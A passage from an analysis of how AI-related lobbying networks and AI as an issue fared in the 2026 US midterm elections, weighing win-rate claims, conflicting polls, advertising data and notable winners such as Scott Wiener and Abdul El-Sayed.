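Predicting these results from party alone would have been right 12 times out of 13, compared with 8 times for predicting that every Public First candidate would win and every Leading the Future candidate would lose. In Florida's 25th district, Leading the Future's Democrat beat Public First's Republican, the reverse of the two networks' usual results.

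Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together claimed a perfect record because all 11 of their general election targets lost. There were actually 10 targets, because both lists include Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. Nine of the 10 were Republicans in a very bad year for their party. If each of those nine had an 80% chance of losing without any AI money, the chance that all nine would lose is about 13%. That chance is higher if a single national swing affected every race, which seems likely. Two of the targets were also Leading the Future candidates in Gage's list, so the same result can count as a win for one side and a loss for the other.

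Win rates can also overstate a group's influence. Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network, backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future likewise spent most of its general election money on safe seats.

### How much AI mattered to voters

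Polls give very different figures for how much AI influenced votes. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, found that only 1% of voters named AI as the main reason for their vote, the lowest share for any option. An NBC exit poll cited by Gage found that 56% considered AI and data centers a crucial or major factor. These results can both be accurate, because voters who must pick one issue mostly choose the economy but can call several issues major. Someone who voted over the cost of living may also have been thinking of an electricity bill they blame on a data center.

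The two best-known analyses of the election are compatible, because an issue can be prominent in campaigns and still change few votes. Hashim, writing in the AI newsletter Transformer, concludes that AI did not decide people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures. WilmerHale, a law firm that advises companies, calls AI "a newly prominent issue" among many factors, because candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots. WilmerHale was also writing for clients who may have to answer to the new Congress, and legislators' interest in AI matters more to those clients than AI's effect on the result.

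Campaign advertising is better evidence that politicians think AI is a useful subject. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that technology and AI rank sixth among topics by Democratic advertising spending, ahead of crime. Most of these advertisements were about issues such as data centers and tax breaks, but one in Montana featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning of human extinction. The campaign that paid for it presumably expected it to help, or at least not to sound ridiculous.

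Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the day after the election had records in favour of rapid AI adoption. This would suggest that those records contributed to their defeats if such records were much rarer among Republicans who kept their seats, but the count covers only those who lost. Researchers could learn more by comparing candidates of the same party in similar districts who did and did not face AI advertising. In 2026 there were too few such races, and the groups that bought the advertising did not choose them at random.

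The results are better evidence of how much legislators will fear a lobby than of how well it persuades voters. A lobby can influence legislators without winning many elections if they believe it could end their careers. Leading the Future spent millions and failed to save its candidates in close races, so Hashim expects members of Congress to worry less about it. But it still has just over $20 million and says it is preparing for 2028, when the national mood may suit its candidates better.

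Two of the winners may matter more for extinction risk than the election totals. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won the San Francisco House seat that Nancy Pelosi had held. In Michigan, Abdul El-Sayed won a Senate seat after calling in October for a ban on superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. From January, both will be able to introduce bills and question AI executives. Their victories don't prove that voters wanted their AI policies, since Wiener ran in a safely Democratic district and El-Sayed in a very good year for Democrats.
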